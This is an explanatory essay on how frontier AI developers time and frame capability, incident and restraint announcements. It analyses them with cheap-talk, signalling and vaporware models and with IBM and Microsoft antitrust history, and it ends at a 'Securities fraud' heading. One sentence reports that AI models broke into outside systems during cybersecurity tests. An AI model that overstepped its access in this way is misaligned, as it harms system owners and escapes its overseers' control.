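# Strategic capability announcements by frontier AI developers and their effects on safety

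## What developers announce, to whom and why it matters

Frontier developers are the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, investors, staff and political influence. They are also the main source of information about what their models can do, what has gone wrong with them and what the companies are holding back. Much of this information comes out before anyone outside the company can use the model.

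On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented new results on ten long-open problems and credited them to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The announcement showed customers that a stronger model was coming and gave rivals a sense of how far ahead OpenAI might be. It gave no release date, price or settled name, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Officials in Washington already knew about Astra. Constantin's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) reported on July 26 that a briefing was coming, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described a preview of Astra as chief executive Sam Altman's main topic in meetings with the administration that week. OpenAI released the model in early September as GPT-6 Astra,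 according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The August statement was therefore a preannouncement, a public statement about a product made before customers can obtain it.

Does rivalry shape when developers make such claims, and what they say? If so, does this distort how people perceive risk, how governments regulate, or how hard the companies race (that is, develop or release faster than they would choose to if their rivals also slowed down)? The answers matter to governments. When Altman visited, the Trump administration was close to issuing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, and Axios saw the industry's July manifestos as attempts to influence which risks would come first in that review.

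### Claims and their audiences

A capability claim is a developer's statement of what a model can do, such as a test score, a demonstration or a list of solved problems. An incident claim is a developer's public account of harm, misuse or unintended behavior. In July 2026, for example, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A restraint claim is a developer's statement that it is withholding, delaying or pausing something for safety, or is willing to do so. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports one from September 2026, when OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

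An announcement can be of more than one kind. A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, also tells everyone that the model is powerful.

Each audience has a different decision to make, so a developer plausibly wants each to come away with a different belief.

| Audience | Capability claim | Incident claim | Restraint claim |
|---|---|---|---|
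| Customers | This model is worth buying, or worth waiting for | The company understands the fault and has fixed it | Whatever is on sale has passed a strict test |
| Investors | The company leads, and revenue will follow | Management finds problems early and can contain them | There is something valuable in reserve |
| Recruits | The most interesting work happens here | Safety staff have real problems to study | The company acts on its principles |
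| Rivals | Catching up will be expensive | The hazard is common to the industry | Slowing down will not mean losing |
| Regulators | The company is a national asset and worth consulting | It reports candidly without compulsion | Voluntary limits work, or the same limits should bind everyone |
| The public | AI will be useful | The company is honest | Safety comes before sales |

These aims conflict because safeguards that reassure regulators get in the way of paying users. OpenAI and Anthropic balanced them differently in their launches of early September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic told its customers to expect 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Both companies were preparing to go public,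 and Anthropic was further along.

The same statement can affect different audiences differently. Fortune (2026) argued that engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors had responded well to public warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because they saw them as a sign of diligence. Citing the airline industry, the magazine also argued that voicing a fear about your own product can be worse than keeping quiet. Amodei replied, in a response Willison (2026) reproduced on August 16, that the public's poor opinion of AI comes mainly from a much older distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry.

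### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the audience cannot check it. Such statements are often still informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job when her ability is high and miserable in the demanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so much more that she wants it whatever her ability, she will say her ability is high in either case, and the employer learns nothing from her statement.

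In most real conversations, the speaker's and listener's interests only partly align. Sally may have true ability *t* and want the employer to believe it is *t + b*, which is only slightly higher, because a large exaggeration would land her in a job she cannot do. Precise statements then stop being credible, because the employer discounts what she says and she exaggerates more to make up for it. Rough statements can still be credible. If she can only say "fair" or "excellent", a fair candidate may not want to claim to be excellent, because the exaggeration would be too large to benefit her. The larger *b* is, the vaguer her statements must be to be credible. A developer has a large *b* when it describes an unreleased model to investors, and a smaller one when it describes the model to customers who will have it in a month and can cancel.

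Public announcements reach several audiences at once, which changes the developer's incentives. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a speaker whom neither audience could believe in private may be believable in public. Suppose a developer's new model is either strong or ordinary, and the developer always wants investors to think it is strong and regulators to think it is ordinary. If the model is strong, the developer might gain 3 from investors believing the truth rather than the opposite, and lose 1 from regulators doing so. If the model is ordinary, the developer might lose 1 with investors and gain 3 with regulators. Facing either audience alone, the developer would lie in one of the two cases. Facing both, it gains 2 by telling the truth in each case, so both audiences can believe it.

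Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and it depends on the two temptations pulling in opposite directions. If a reputation for strength also helps a firm in Washington, the temptations reinforce each other and the discipline disappears. Altman's July previews suggest that such a reputation sometimes does help there. The paper also analyzes a firm that addresses the capital market while a possible rival listens. If the firm cares more about scaring off the rival than about raising money, investors can't trust a statement that they could have trusted without the rival listening. Formal models of vaporware (preannounced products that arrive very late, in lesser form or never) depend on much the same temptation.

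A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it would be too expensive for a sender who lacked the quality being signaled. A long warranty is one example. If a repair costs $150, and over ten years a well-made washing machine needs one repair and a badly made one needs six, a ten-year warranty costs the good manufacturer $150 and the bad one $900. If buyers will pay $400 more for a machine with the warranty, only the good manufacturer profits from offering it, so buyers can infer that a machine with the warranty is well made.

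Whether an announcement works as a signal depends on the difference in cost between companies, which people most often forget when they judge claims of restraint. OpenAI gave up some sales when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company with a disappointing model would give up very little by shelving it, and could also cite safety concerns. Outsiders need some idea of what the model would have earned to read the decision as a signal of concern for safety.

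Signals also differ in when the sender bears their costs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a state with powerful AI could convince another state that it will not abuse its advantage, models sunk costs and tying hands among other mechanisms. The sender bears a sunk cost, such as computing time spent on safety tests, whatever happens later. Tying hands means making a commitment that penalizes the sender only if it breaks its word. A company's published promise to pause therefore ties its hands only if breaking it would bring a lawsuit, resignations or lost contracts, and without such a penalty the promise is cheap talk.

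### Verifiable disclosure and the meaning of silence

A verifiable disclosure is a statement that the sender can withhold but others can check once it is made. An example from the economics site VoxEU is a restaurant with a hygiene grade of B. The owner can post the grade or leave the window empty, but would run a serious risk by posting an A.

Customers can infer something about a restaurant that doesn't post its grade. Suppose grades run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally common, and customers assume that any restaurant without a posted grade is average, a 3. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 gain by posting. Customers then assume that a restaurant that hasn't posted is a 2 on average, so the 3s post as well. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s have reason to post. Economists call this process unraveling, and it ends with only the 1s not posting and customers knowing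 that they are 1s.

It works less well with real people. In experiments described on VoxEU, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin gave one player a number, which the player could reveal truthfully or keep secret. The other player had to guess the number. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of their silence. When the researchers told guessers what fraction of players with each number had revealed it, guesses improved and more players disclosed their numbers.

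A further condition, especially important for AI, is that the audience must know the sender has something to reveal. Diners know that a restaurant has been inspected, but nobody outside an AI developer knows every test its staff ran, so a company with a bad result can look exactly like a company with no result. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into a Market for Lemons?* (2026) argues that as long as model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits, are voluntary, a developer can choose what to include, and leaving things out can be profitable.

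The Astra announcement mixed checkable and uncheckable claims. OpenAI published each proof with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a program accepts a proof only if every step follows. Anyone could run the program that day, and OpenAI's motives had no bearing on the result. A mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem, as SiliconANGLE pointed out. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 for the computing needed to find all ten solutions. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the release, took this as the cost of each problem. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without reaching a solution. OpenAI must have some idea of that number, so its omission is mild evidence that the number is unflattering, though the company may just have thought it uninteresting.

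### False, selective, timed and self-serving claims

Critics of AI announcements tend to run several complaints together under the word "hype", and they need different evidence.

A developer's claim about its model can be false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the database of Erdős problems and had not known of those papers, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Weil may have made an honest mistake, and a competitive company may be slower to catch mistakes that make it look good.

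A claim can also be true but selective. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a share offering at which the firm's officers present audited accounts, a reviewed forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. All of it may be accurate, but the buyer still has to wonder what the officers chose to leave out. The Astra results drew this complaint. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the sphere-packing proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator but presented it as original, and that the key step in the group-theory result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. This does not invalidate the theorems, but it undermined OpenAI's statement that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the company reworded.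 Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper and blamed "the big PR machine". If he is right, the distortion arose between the research and the press release, and someone who read only the paper would have been better informed.

A company can also be accused of timing an announcement strategically, even when its claims are accurate. Days before the Astra results, Anthropic had published cryptographic weaknesses found by Claude Mythos Preview, and Willison wrote that it was now "OpenAI's turn to flex". The timing is consistent with a reply to Anthropic, but it is equally consistent with Altman's week in Washington, and the proofs may have been finished that Friday. Two close dates are weak evidence of a response in an industry that announces something nearly every week. A document showing that a company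 moved its announcement date would be much stronger.

Some sincere claims also benefit the people who make them. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* described how both companies called for international means of slowing AI development in early June 2026 and filed confidentially to go public in the same fortnight. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported critics' view that such warnings were "fear-mongering" or a calculated appeal to investors. In remarks to the BBC quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender placed them in a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The Next Web also offered a more charitable reading, in which the companies believe the danger is real and want limits that would bind their competitors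 too. People can believe a warning and also profit from giving it, so evidence of profit does not settle whether the companies are sincere.

A speaker's motive for giving a warning does not show that the warning is wrong. According to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, logic textbooks call inferring that a claim is false from the speaker's motive a circumstantial *ad hominem*, and treat it as irrelevant to the claim's merits. But motive does bear on how far to trust a person's word when there is no other evidence. Farrell and Rabin think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" That question is fair to ask about the $2,000, but it has no bearing on a proof that a computer has checked.

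### Four tests for an announcement

The same four questions apply to every case from 2023 to 2026, whichever company is speaking.

The first wording of a developer's announcement matters most, because investors, reporters and officials acted on it and companies edit their pages. The corrected version of the Astra announcement, for example, does not show what the mathematicians objected to.

Outsiders could check the Astra proofs immediately, and specialists traced the borrowed ideas within a few days, but the model wasn't released for about a month. By then the solutions were public, so re-solving the same problems with the released version would have shown little about how the model first found them.

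The relevant test of a company's claim is how much more a company would lose by making it without the substance to back it up. A company that publishes proofs risks quick embarrassment if they fail, even when the computing is nearly free. It risks much less by publishing an essay that calls for a global slowdown.

The hardest of the four questions is what changed after the announcement, because answering it requires a guess at what would have happened anyway. Rivals may move a release, governments may write a rule, and a developer may alter its safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power it puts into testing and reducing risk. For example, GPT-6 Astra and a new set of Anthropic models came out at about the same time, a month after the August announcement, but both companies may have fixed those dates long before it.

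## How early and false product announcements deter rivals

A model of how customers and rivals decide makes it easier to guess what would have happened without an announcement. Economists have built several for the computer industry, where by the 1960s firms were already announcing products long before they could ship them. The US Justice Department accused IBM of doing this with its System/360 computers to hurt competitors. The economists Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood (1983) defended the practice, arguing that true announcements can only help competition and that false ones are improbable because a firm that broke its promises would lose its customers' trust. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) quotes this defense at length. Economists have since found exceptions to both claims.

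### True announcements that make buyers wait

Farrell and Saloner showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) that even a true announcement can do harm. In their model, the announcement is accurate and everyone believes it. Buyers arrive one after another and choose between an old product with many users and a new one that is incompatible with it. Each product becomes more valuable as more people use it (a network effect).

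Someone who arrives on launch day has to weigh being the new product's first user against being the old product's last. Lai (2009), in *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*, works through a simple version. Say that one buyer arrives each month and that, with x users, the old product is worth a + bx a month and the new one c + dx. The monthly interest rate is r, and the old product has T users on launch day. A buyer who expects everyone later to choose the new product will choose it too if

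c + d/r ≥ a + bT.

The term d/r is the value of the new network's expected growth. The old product has no such term because its network will have stopped growing.

Now suppose the maker announces the new product k months early, and everyone who arrives in the meantime waits for it. The new product then has k users on launch day and the old one only T − k, so the condition becomes

c + dk + d/r ≥ a + b(T − k).

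The left side is now higher and the right side lower, so a product that would have failed as a surprise can succeed. Early arrivals must also be willing to go without a product for up to k months, which limits how far ahead a company can usefully announce.

People who wait for the new product choose to and expect to gain. But owners of the old product find that its network has stopped growing, and some later buyers would have preferred the old product if others were still joining it. Their losses can exceed the gains of those who waited, so a true announcement can leave people worse off overall by moving the market to the new product. The new product's maker could have won the same early buyers by cutting its price, as Lai points out, but the announcement costs it nothing.

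Some evidence suggests that buyers do wait. Choi and colleagues cite Dranove and Gandal (2003), who found that the announcement of DIVX, a competing disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs. DVDs won anyway, so the case supports the theory's claim about delay but provides little evidence about whether an announcement can make the worse product win.

### Bluffing to keep a rival out

All announcements in Farrell and Saloner's model are true. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) considered deliberate vaporware aimed at competitors. In their model, an established firm knows more than its rival about its own coming product. The firm makes an announcement, and the rival then decides whether to develop a competing product. A false announcement has a cost for the firm, but it may still be worth making if the rival gives up. Choi and colleagues object that Bayus, Jain and Rao assume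 this cost without explaining where it comes from.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a penalty for bluffing. An incumbent has a new product with probability 0.4, and only the incumbent knows whether it does. It can announce a new product or stay silent. A rival then decides whether to enter the market. Entry costs the rival 10, and it will earn 4 if the new product exists and 16 if it doesn't. Entry reduces the incumbent's profit by 12, and an incumbent that announces a product it doesn't have pays a penalty of 3 when the truth comes out.

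In 40 of every 100 such markets, the incumbent has a product and announces it. In the other 60, the incumbent bluffs two-thirds of the time, which makes 40 bluffs. A rival that hears an announcement therefore faces even odds that the product is real. It expects to earn 10, exactly the cost of entering, so it has no reason to prefer entering or staying out. Two-thirds is the only stable rate of bluffing. If bluffs were rarer, the rival would stay out after every announcement, and every incumbent without a product would then want to bluff. If they were more common, the rival would always enter, and a bluffer would pay the penalty without deterring it.

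The same reasoning determines how often the rival enters. An incumbent without a product loses 12 if it stays silent, because the rival infers from silence that there is no product and enters. If the rival enters after 75% of announcements, a bluffer loses 3 plus 75% of 12, which is also 12. If the rival entered less often, every incumbent without a product would bluff.

Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 changes the rate of entry but not the frequency of bluffing. The rival's earnings and costs are the same, so it still takes 40 bluffs to 40 true announcements to leave the rival undecided. A bluffer now expects to lose 9 plus 12 times the chance of entry. When that chance is 25%, the total is 12, the same as the loss from entry itself. Bluffing ends only if the penalty is above 12, because a bluff then costs more than the entry it might prevent.

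| Penalty for a bluff | Share of incumbents without a product that bluff | Entry after an announcement | Entry overall | Expected loss of an incumbent with a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | two-thirds | 75% | 80% | 9 |
| 9 | two-thirds | 25% | 40% | 3 |
| above 12 | none | 0% | 60% | 0 |

So a moderately heavier penalty makes bluffs more convincing but no less common. The loss to an incumbent with a real product falls from 9 to 3, and the rival stays out of many markets where it would have done well. The rival enters half the markets that have no new product when the penalty is 9, and all of them when it is above 12. Someone who wanted more competition but could not make the penalty large enough to stop bluffing might do better to leave it small.

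The result also depends on how likely the rival thought it was, before any announcement, that the incumbent had a product. If that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.4, a rival that learns nothing more expects to earn 8.8, which is less than the 10 it costs to enter. Every incumbent can then announce a product, whether or not it has one, and the rival stays out even though it knows it can't learn anything from the announcement.

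Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, reached much the same result in a fuller model without a penalty. An incumbent sells a durable product to customers who know that a better version may follow, but only the incumbent knows whether it has one. It decides how many units of the current version to sell, while customers and a possible rival watch its behavior for clues. Haan proved that an incumbent with no better version always finds it worthwhile to imitate one that has it, so its behavior never reveals which kind it is.

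The rival must rely on its initial beliefs. According to the supplemental materials to Haan's paper, it stays out if the probability that the incumbent has nothing is below 9F/(1 − q)², where F is the cost of entry and q is the fraction of potential customers who buy the current version. When q is a half, this threshold is 36F, so with an entry cost of 0.02 in the model's units, the rival stays out unless it thinks there is at least a 72% chance that the incumbent has nothing.

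Customers lose from this even when the new version is real, because they pay more for the old one than they would if they knew it was about to be replaced. If the chance of a new version is one-half, their expected benefit under Haan's formulas is about 6% lower than it would be if everyone knew the truth. But the extra profit also gives the incumbent more reason to pay for research, and without that research there might be no new version. Haan therefore leaves the overall effect open.

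### The Osborne effect

A firm that says a better product is coming gives customers a reason not to buy its current one. People call this the Osborne effect, after the Osborne Computer Corporation, which went bankrupt in 1983. According to a well-known but disputed story, it failed because it talked too soon about successors to its portable computer.

Haan doesn't use the name, but the customers in his model behave this way. His formulas imply that when half of the potential customers buy, they will pay 0.75 each if they are certain that neither a new version nor a rival is coming, but only 0.5 if they are certain that a new version will arrive in the next period. An incumbent that convinces everyone a new version is coming therefore gives up a third of its current revenue.

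This loss can make an announcement more believable. A firm with a real product gets many of its waiting customers back at launch. A bluffer has nothing to sell them and loses some of them for good, which works like a penalty for bluffing. In the illustration, a bluffer that permanently lost customers worth 6, in addition to its penalty of 3, would be in the position shown in the table's second row. It would bluff as often as before, and the rival would believe it more. The loss is a poor signal if the firm has few current sales, and a new company with nothing on the market can bluff without losing any.

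### Who can afford to lie

Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood expected reputation to keep firms honest. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996), an essay by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, instead treats a reputation for honesty as something a firm can use up. In Levy's model, a firm knows whether it will release an upgrade in period 3, 4 or 5, but its customers don't. Customers prefer the network they expect to win, so promising an upgrade raises the firm's current sales, the opposite of the Osborne effect.

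If customers think an upgrade in period 3 is more likely than not, and put the chance of period 4 above a third, the firm announces period 3 whenever it will actually deliver. When period 3 comes without an upgrade, the firm admits the real date, but by then it has gained customers it would not otherwise have had. The firm exaggerates less if customers are more skeptical. When they put the chance of period 3 below a half, a firm that will deliver in period 4 says so, and a firm that will deliver in period 5 also claims period 4.

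The firm in Levy's model has only one upgrade to announce. Choi and colleagues, in a working paper they published in revised form in 2010, gave the firm a second product and asked how much it would value its reputation. In each of two rounds, the firm privately learns whether its coming product is of high or low quality, then announces that the quality is high or low. Customers buy an existing product or wait, and they learn the new product's quality when it arrives. Firms also differ in research ability, the chance that any given product is of high quality, and each firm knows its own ability.

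Nobody believes an announcement in the second round, since the firm has no further reputation to protect. In the first round, a firm with a poor product can lie to gain customers now or tell the truth to gain customers later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lying would persuade 10 more people to wait, each worth 5 to the firm, and that telling the truth would bring 8 more customers in the next round, each worth 10 if the next product is good and 5 if it is poor. A firm with a 90% chance that its next product will be good expects 76 from honesty and 50 from lying, so it tells the truth. A firm with a 10% chance expects only 44 from honesty, so it lies. Honesty pays more when the chance is above 25%, and lying pays more when it is below.

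Choi and colleagues found this pattern in general. Firms above some level of ability tell the truth about a poor product, and firms below it always claim high quality. Announcements therefore give customers some information, but less than they would if every firm told the truth. Customers who understand this do better on average than they would if no firm could make announcements, even though some firms lie to them. Firms may gain or lose from being able to make announcements.

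*Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (2005), by the same authors, examines their earlier warning that network effects could spoil this result. In its model, one customer arrives before the new product and one after it. If the early customer buys the old product, the later one may buy it too, to be on the same network, even though the new product is slightly better. If the early customer waits, both buy the new product. An exaggerated claim to the early customer can therefore decide both sales, which makes exaggeration more tempting.

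### When silence deters

An announcement can be good news for a rival as well as bad, though all of these accounts treat it only as bad. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) considers an incumbent and a rival that are each unsure whether anyone will want a new kind of product, and that have each made a private forecast. The incumbent announces that it will develop the product or says nothing, and the rival decides how much to spend on research. The rival learns from an announcement that it will have competition, which is discouraging, and that the incumbent thinks there is a market, which is encouraging.

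An announcement can deter a rival or encourage it, depending on how reliable the incumbent's forecasts usually are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the market exists, and would earn 60 there alone or 40 if it had to share. It expects to be alone, so it values the opportunity at 30. If an incumbent known for poor forecasts announces a product, the rival might raise its estimate to only 55%. It now expects to share the market, so it values the opportunity at 55% of 40, or 22, and spends less. If the incumbent's forecasts are usually right, the rival might raise its estimate to 90%. It then values the opportunity at 36 and spends more.

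Ofek and Turut conclude that a poor forecaster with little to gain from making customers wait will announce products it may not intend to develop. A good forecaster in the same position will keep quiet even about a product it is developing, because its silence makes the rival pessimistic about the market. They call this "suddenware". A good forecaster with a lot to gain from customers who wait will tell the truth, even when there is no penalty for lying.

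Ofek and Turut note in their *Technical Appendix* (2012) that customers who put off a purchase because of an incumbent's announcement can also buy the new product from a rival, which gives the rival a larger market and more reason to invest. If the incumbent's real plans are likely to leak, the rival may do best to ignore the announcement and wait for the leak, at the risk of being late.

Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that firms rarely gain from deliberate vaporware now that customers and the press watch them so closely. If so, many firms can realistically choose only between telling the truth and saying nothing. But this depends on outsiders being able to discover a lie, which is much easier when a firm misses a release date than when it makes a claim about its internal research.

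### How far the models fit AI developers

The entry models fit small companies best. A startup deciding whether to build a tool for checking contracts has to consider that the next general-purpose model may do the same job, and an announcement by OpenAI or Google could easily deter it. Rival frontier developers, by contrast, have already paid to enter. In the illustration, a rival that has already spent the 10 will earn 4 even against the new product, so no announcement will make it leave. It may still respond by spending less on its next model, choosing a different specialty or changing a release date. These effects are milder than keeping a rival out of the market, and much harder to observe.

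AI developers also replace their products within months, which weakens the effects that work through customers. Choi and colleagues assume that someone who buys now can't switch later, but a person who pays monthly for an AI model can switch, so they have little reason to wait for the next one. The Osborne effect is weak for the same reason. If a subscription includes the next model, news of that model may even bring in subscribers early, as in Levy's account. A large company about to sign a multi-year contract or build its software around one developer's model is more like the customers in these papers and has more reason to wait.

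Short product cycles should help keep developers honest, because they will need to be believed at the next launch. Choi and colleagues remark that every firm might tell the truth if enough later business were at stake, but they assume that customers learn how good each product was. That assumption is reasonable for a model that goes on sale a month after the company announces it. It is much less reasonable for a claim about an internal system that the developer replaces before anyone outside has used it. A false claim of that kind goes undetected, so the developer faces almost no penalty for making it.

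The effect of an announcement also depends on what rivals already believe. Most people in the industry assume that each leading developer has something stronger in-house than it sells. This resembles the version of the illustration in which the chance of a product is 0.6 and the rival has already taken the unseen product into account. Another vague claim that a powerful model exists should therefore change little, although a specific result that the rival didn't expect could change a lot.

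*How broadly do product preannouncement performance effects generalize*, a study of preannouncements covered by the Wall Street Journal, found that stock prices rose after them whatever the kind of product, though investors were not necessarily right each time. The American Marketing Association's digest *Scholarly Insights* (2017) reports research finding that the stock market's immediate reaction predicts a product's performance when the announcement is detailed and truthful, the firm backs it with advertising, the brand has a high reputation, the innovation is incremental, and the market segment is not very competitive. Frontier AI does not meet the last two conditions, so a jump in a developer's valuation after an announcement is weak evidence that the model is good.

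If investors reward announcements whether or not they are true, announcements can also lose their power to deter rivals. In the illustration with a penalty of 3, suppose that any announcement, true or false, brings the incumbent 5 from investors. Bluffing is then profitable even if the rival is certain to enter, so every incumbent without a product bluffs. The rival hears an announcement in every market, expects to earn 11.2 and always enters. A government that gives contracts or a hearing to whichever company sounds most capable would have the same effect. Rivals who know that a developer is raising money or courting officials should therefore discount its claims. Announcements would become credible again only if the penalty for a false one outweighed the reward.

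Farrell and Saloner's finding that true announcements can distort a market applies best to frontier AI, because it doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. It requires network effects, though, and those are stronger for the tools and habits that develop around a model than for the model itself. The link between ability and honesty also applies in part. A developer that expects to lead next year has more to lose from a false claim, so the same claim deserves more suspicion when it comes from a developer that is falling behind.

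The prediction that a strong claim will make rivals hold back is the one most likely to prove backwards. Doubt about whether an approach will work at all often restrains a developer, and a rival's success removes that doubt. In its August announcement, OpenAI revealed to Google and Anthropic that a language model could solve long-open mathematical problems for roughly $2,000 of computing, but it didn't disclose what the model had cost to train. A company that wanted to discourage competitors would have been wiser to emphasize how expensive its lead had been to build. Competitors that already have the staff and the computers are more likely to take such news as a reason to hurry, and the effect on safety depends on how far behind they think they are.

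Ofek and Turut's results also make the number of AI announcements puzzling. Frontier developers have usually tested what they are describing, so they resemble good forecasters, and they gain little from making customers wait a few weeks. Such a firm should stay silent if it mainly wants to keep rivals from investing, yet these companies announce something nearly every week. They may expect the news to leak anyway, or they may misjudge how rivals will react. More likely, most of the announcements are for investors, recruits and officials, and the companies accept that they will also encourage rivals somewhat.

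## What the law punishes

The law can provide part of the penalty for a false announcement. In the United States, antitrust law protects competition and securities law protects investors. A California statute has also banned some false statements about the dangers of AI since January 2026. The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents.

### IBM's phantom computers

In August 1963 Control Data, a young computer company in Minnesota, announced the 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. IBM responded with plans for a very large System/360 machine. According to *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, a personal research page by michalbrennek, IBM never built the first version, the Model 92, and instead scaled the design back to the Model 91. IBM announced the Model 91 in November 1964, first delivered it in October 1967, and made only about 15.

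Time's *Computers* reported that many potential buyers of Control Data's 6600 held off, and that the company lost as many as 50 sales. In December 1968 Control Data sued IBM, alleging 37 violations of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. A full page of the complaint was titled "Paper Machines and Phantom Computers", according to Reason's *IBM* (1974). Control Data also complained in the suit about an earlier IBM scientific computer. IBM had delayed that machine at least four times, cut its power in half and delivered fewer than a dozen.

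It is hard to tell how many of the 50 sales Control Data lost because of IBM's announcement. The 6600 had problems of its own, and Time noted that debugging it took longer than Control Data expected. IBM pointed out that its "spectacularly successful competitor" had grown from less than $1 million in assets to $465 million in about a decade. Reason, which sympathized with IBM, asked whether the company had lied or merely planned badly. The magazine cited a survey of 400 data-processing managers, who ranked IBM first among the major manufacturers for living up to its claims.

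No court decided the question, because the companies settled in January 1973. Control Data got IBM's data-services subsidiary, about $30 million in research contracts, and a promise that IBM would stay out of the data-services business for six years. michalbrennek values the settlement at about $80 million. Control Data also destroyed its computerized index to IBM's internal documents, which government lawyers had been using in their own case against IBM. The government dropped that case in 1982, calling it "without merit".

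Another competitor, Telex, came closer to proving that IBM timed its announcements strategically. Testimony at its trial described a secret 1970 IBM task force that had recommended timing announcements to confuse other companies' plans and keep customers waiting for something new. Telex won in 1973, mostly on other grounds, and lost on appeal in 1975.

### Judge Sporkin and Microsoft

In July 1994 the Justice Department sued Microsoft and proposed a settlement on the same day. The complaint dealt mainly with contracts under which computer makers paid Microsoft for every machine they sold, including machines without Microsoft's operating system. It didn't mention vaporware. But a federal judge must find that such a settlement is in the public interest, and Judge Stanley Sporkin had spent part of that summer reading *Hard Drive*, a book that accused Microsoft of announcing products to freeze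 its competitors' sales. He raised the accusation at one hearing after another.

Microsoft's lawyer told the judge that the allegation was false. Gary Reback, a lawyer for anonymous competitors, then sent the court two self-evaluations by Microsoft employees. One employee listed "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers" as an achievement. The other described a plan to reduce the advantage that Borland, a rival software company, had from being first, "by preannouncing with an aggressive communications campaign". Microsoft accepted that the documents were genuine and defended the practice as ordinary competition. Its lawyer argued that an announcement was vaporware only if no product existed at the time, regardless of whether the company missed the promised date.

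Sporkin refused to approve the settlement in February 1995. He explained in *Memorandum Opinion* that the government had told him too little, the settlement covered too few products, its enforcement provisions were weak, and it ignored practices that Microsoft intended to continue. Of these practices, vaporware troubled him most. Customers were already reluctant to leave the dominant operating system, so Microsoft could keep them from switching to a better one by promising that an equally good product, compatible with their existing software, was coming. This is close to Farrell and Saloner's argument about network effects, though Sporkin was concerned with false promises.

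The appeals court reversed Sporkin in June. Silberman (1995), in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, held that a judge who reviews a settlement cannot evaluate charges that the government chose not to bring. He also noted that Sporkin had left out Microsoft's explanation that it announced products early to give other software companies time to write compatible programs. TidBITS's *Microsoft Antitrust Victory* (1995) reported that the court gave the case to a different judge with orders to approve the settlement. The appeals court did not rule on whether Microsoft's announcements were legal.

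### A test that almost nobody fails

The test that lawyers and economists quote from this dispute comes from a brief that the U.S. Department of Justice filed while Sporkin was deciding. The *Memorandum Of The United States Of America* (January 1995) argued that a preannouncement breaks antitrust law only if the company knows it is false and it helps the company gain, keep or use market power.

It is hard to prove that a company knew its statement was false. The brief cites a 1953 case in which a company never released the product it had announced, and the court still found no violation. Software is often late for innocent reasons. Levy's example is Microsoft's DOS 5.0, which the trade press expected as early as the first quarter of 1991 and which came out that June. Showing that a company wanted to hurt a competitor doesn't help either. Every company that improves its product or cuts its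 price wants to take sales from someone, so courts look at what the company did. On this view, the two Microsoft self-evaluations prove very little, because an employee can preannounce a real product to discourage people from buying Borland's.

A plaintiff who can prove a lie must still show that it affected the market. Courts presume that misleading statements to buyers have a negligible effect on competition, and in 1995 the Justice Department knew of no case in which a false preannouncement had affected competition enough to be illegal. Deception by a monopolist can be illegal. In 2001, the same appeals court held Microsoft liable for misleading programmers into thinking its Java tools produced software that would run on any system. But those programmers were already using the tools, and Microsoft had a monopoly to protect.

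Several frontier developers compete closely and none has an obvious monopoly, so even a proven lie about a model would probably not meet the second half of the test. The test also exempts the true announcements that Farrell and Saloner worried about. That seems right, even though such announcements can do harm, because otherwise courts would stop companies from telling customers the truth.

### Securities fraud

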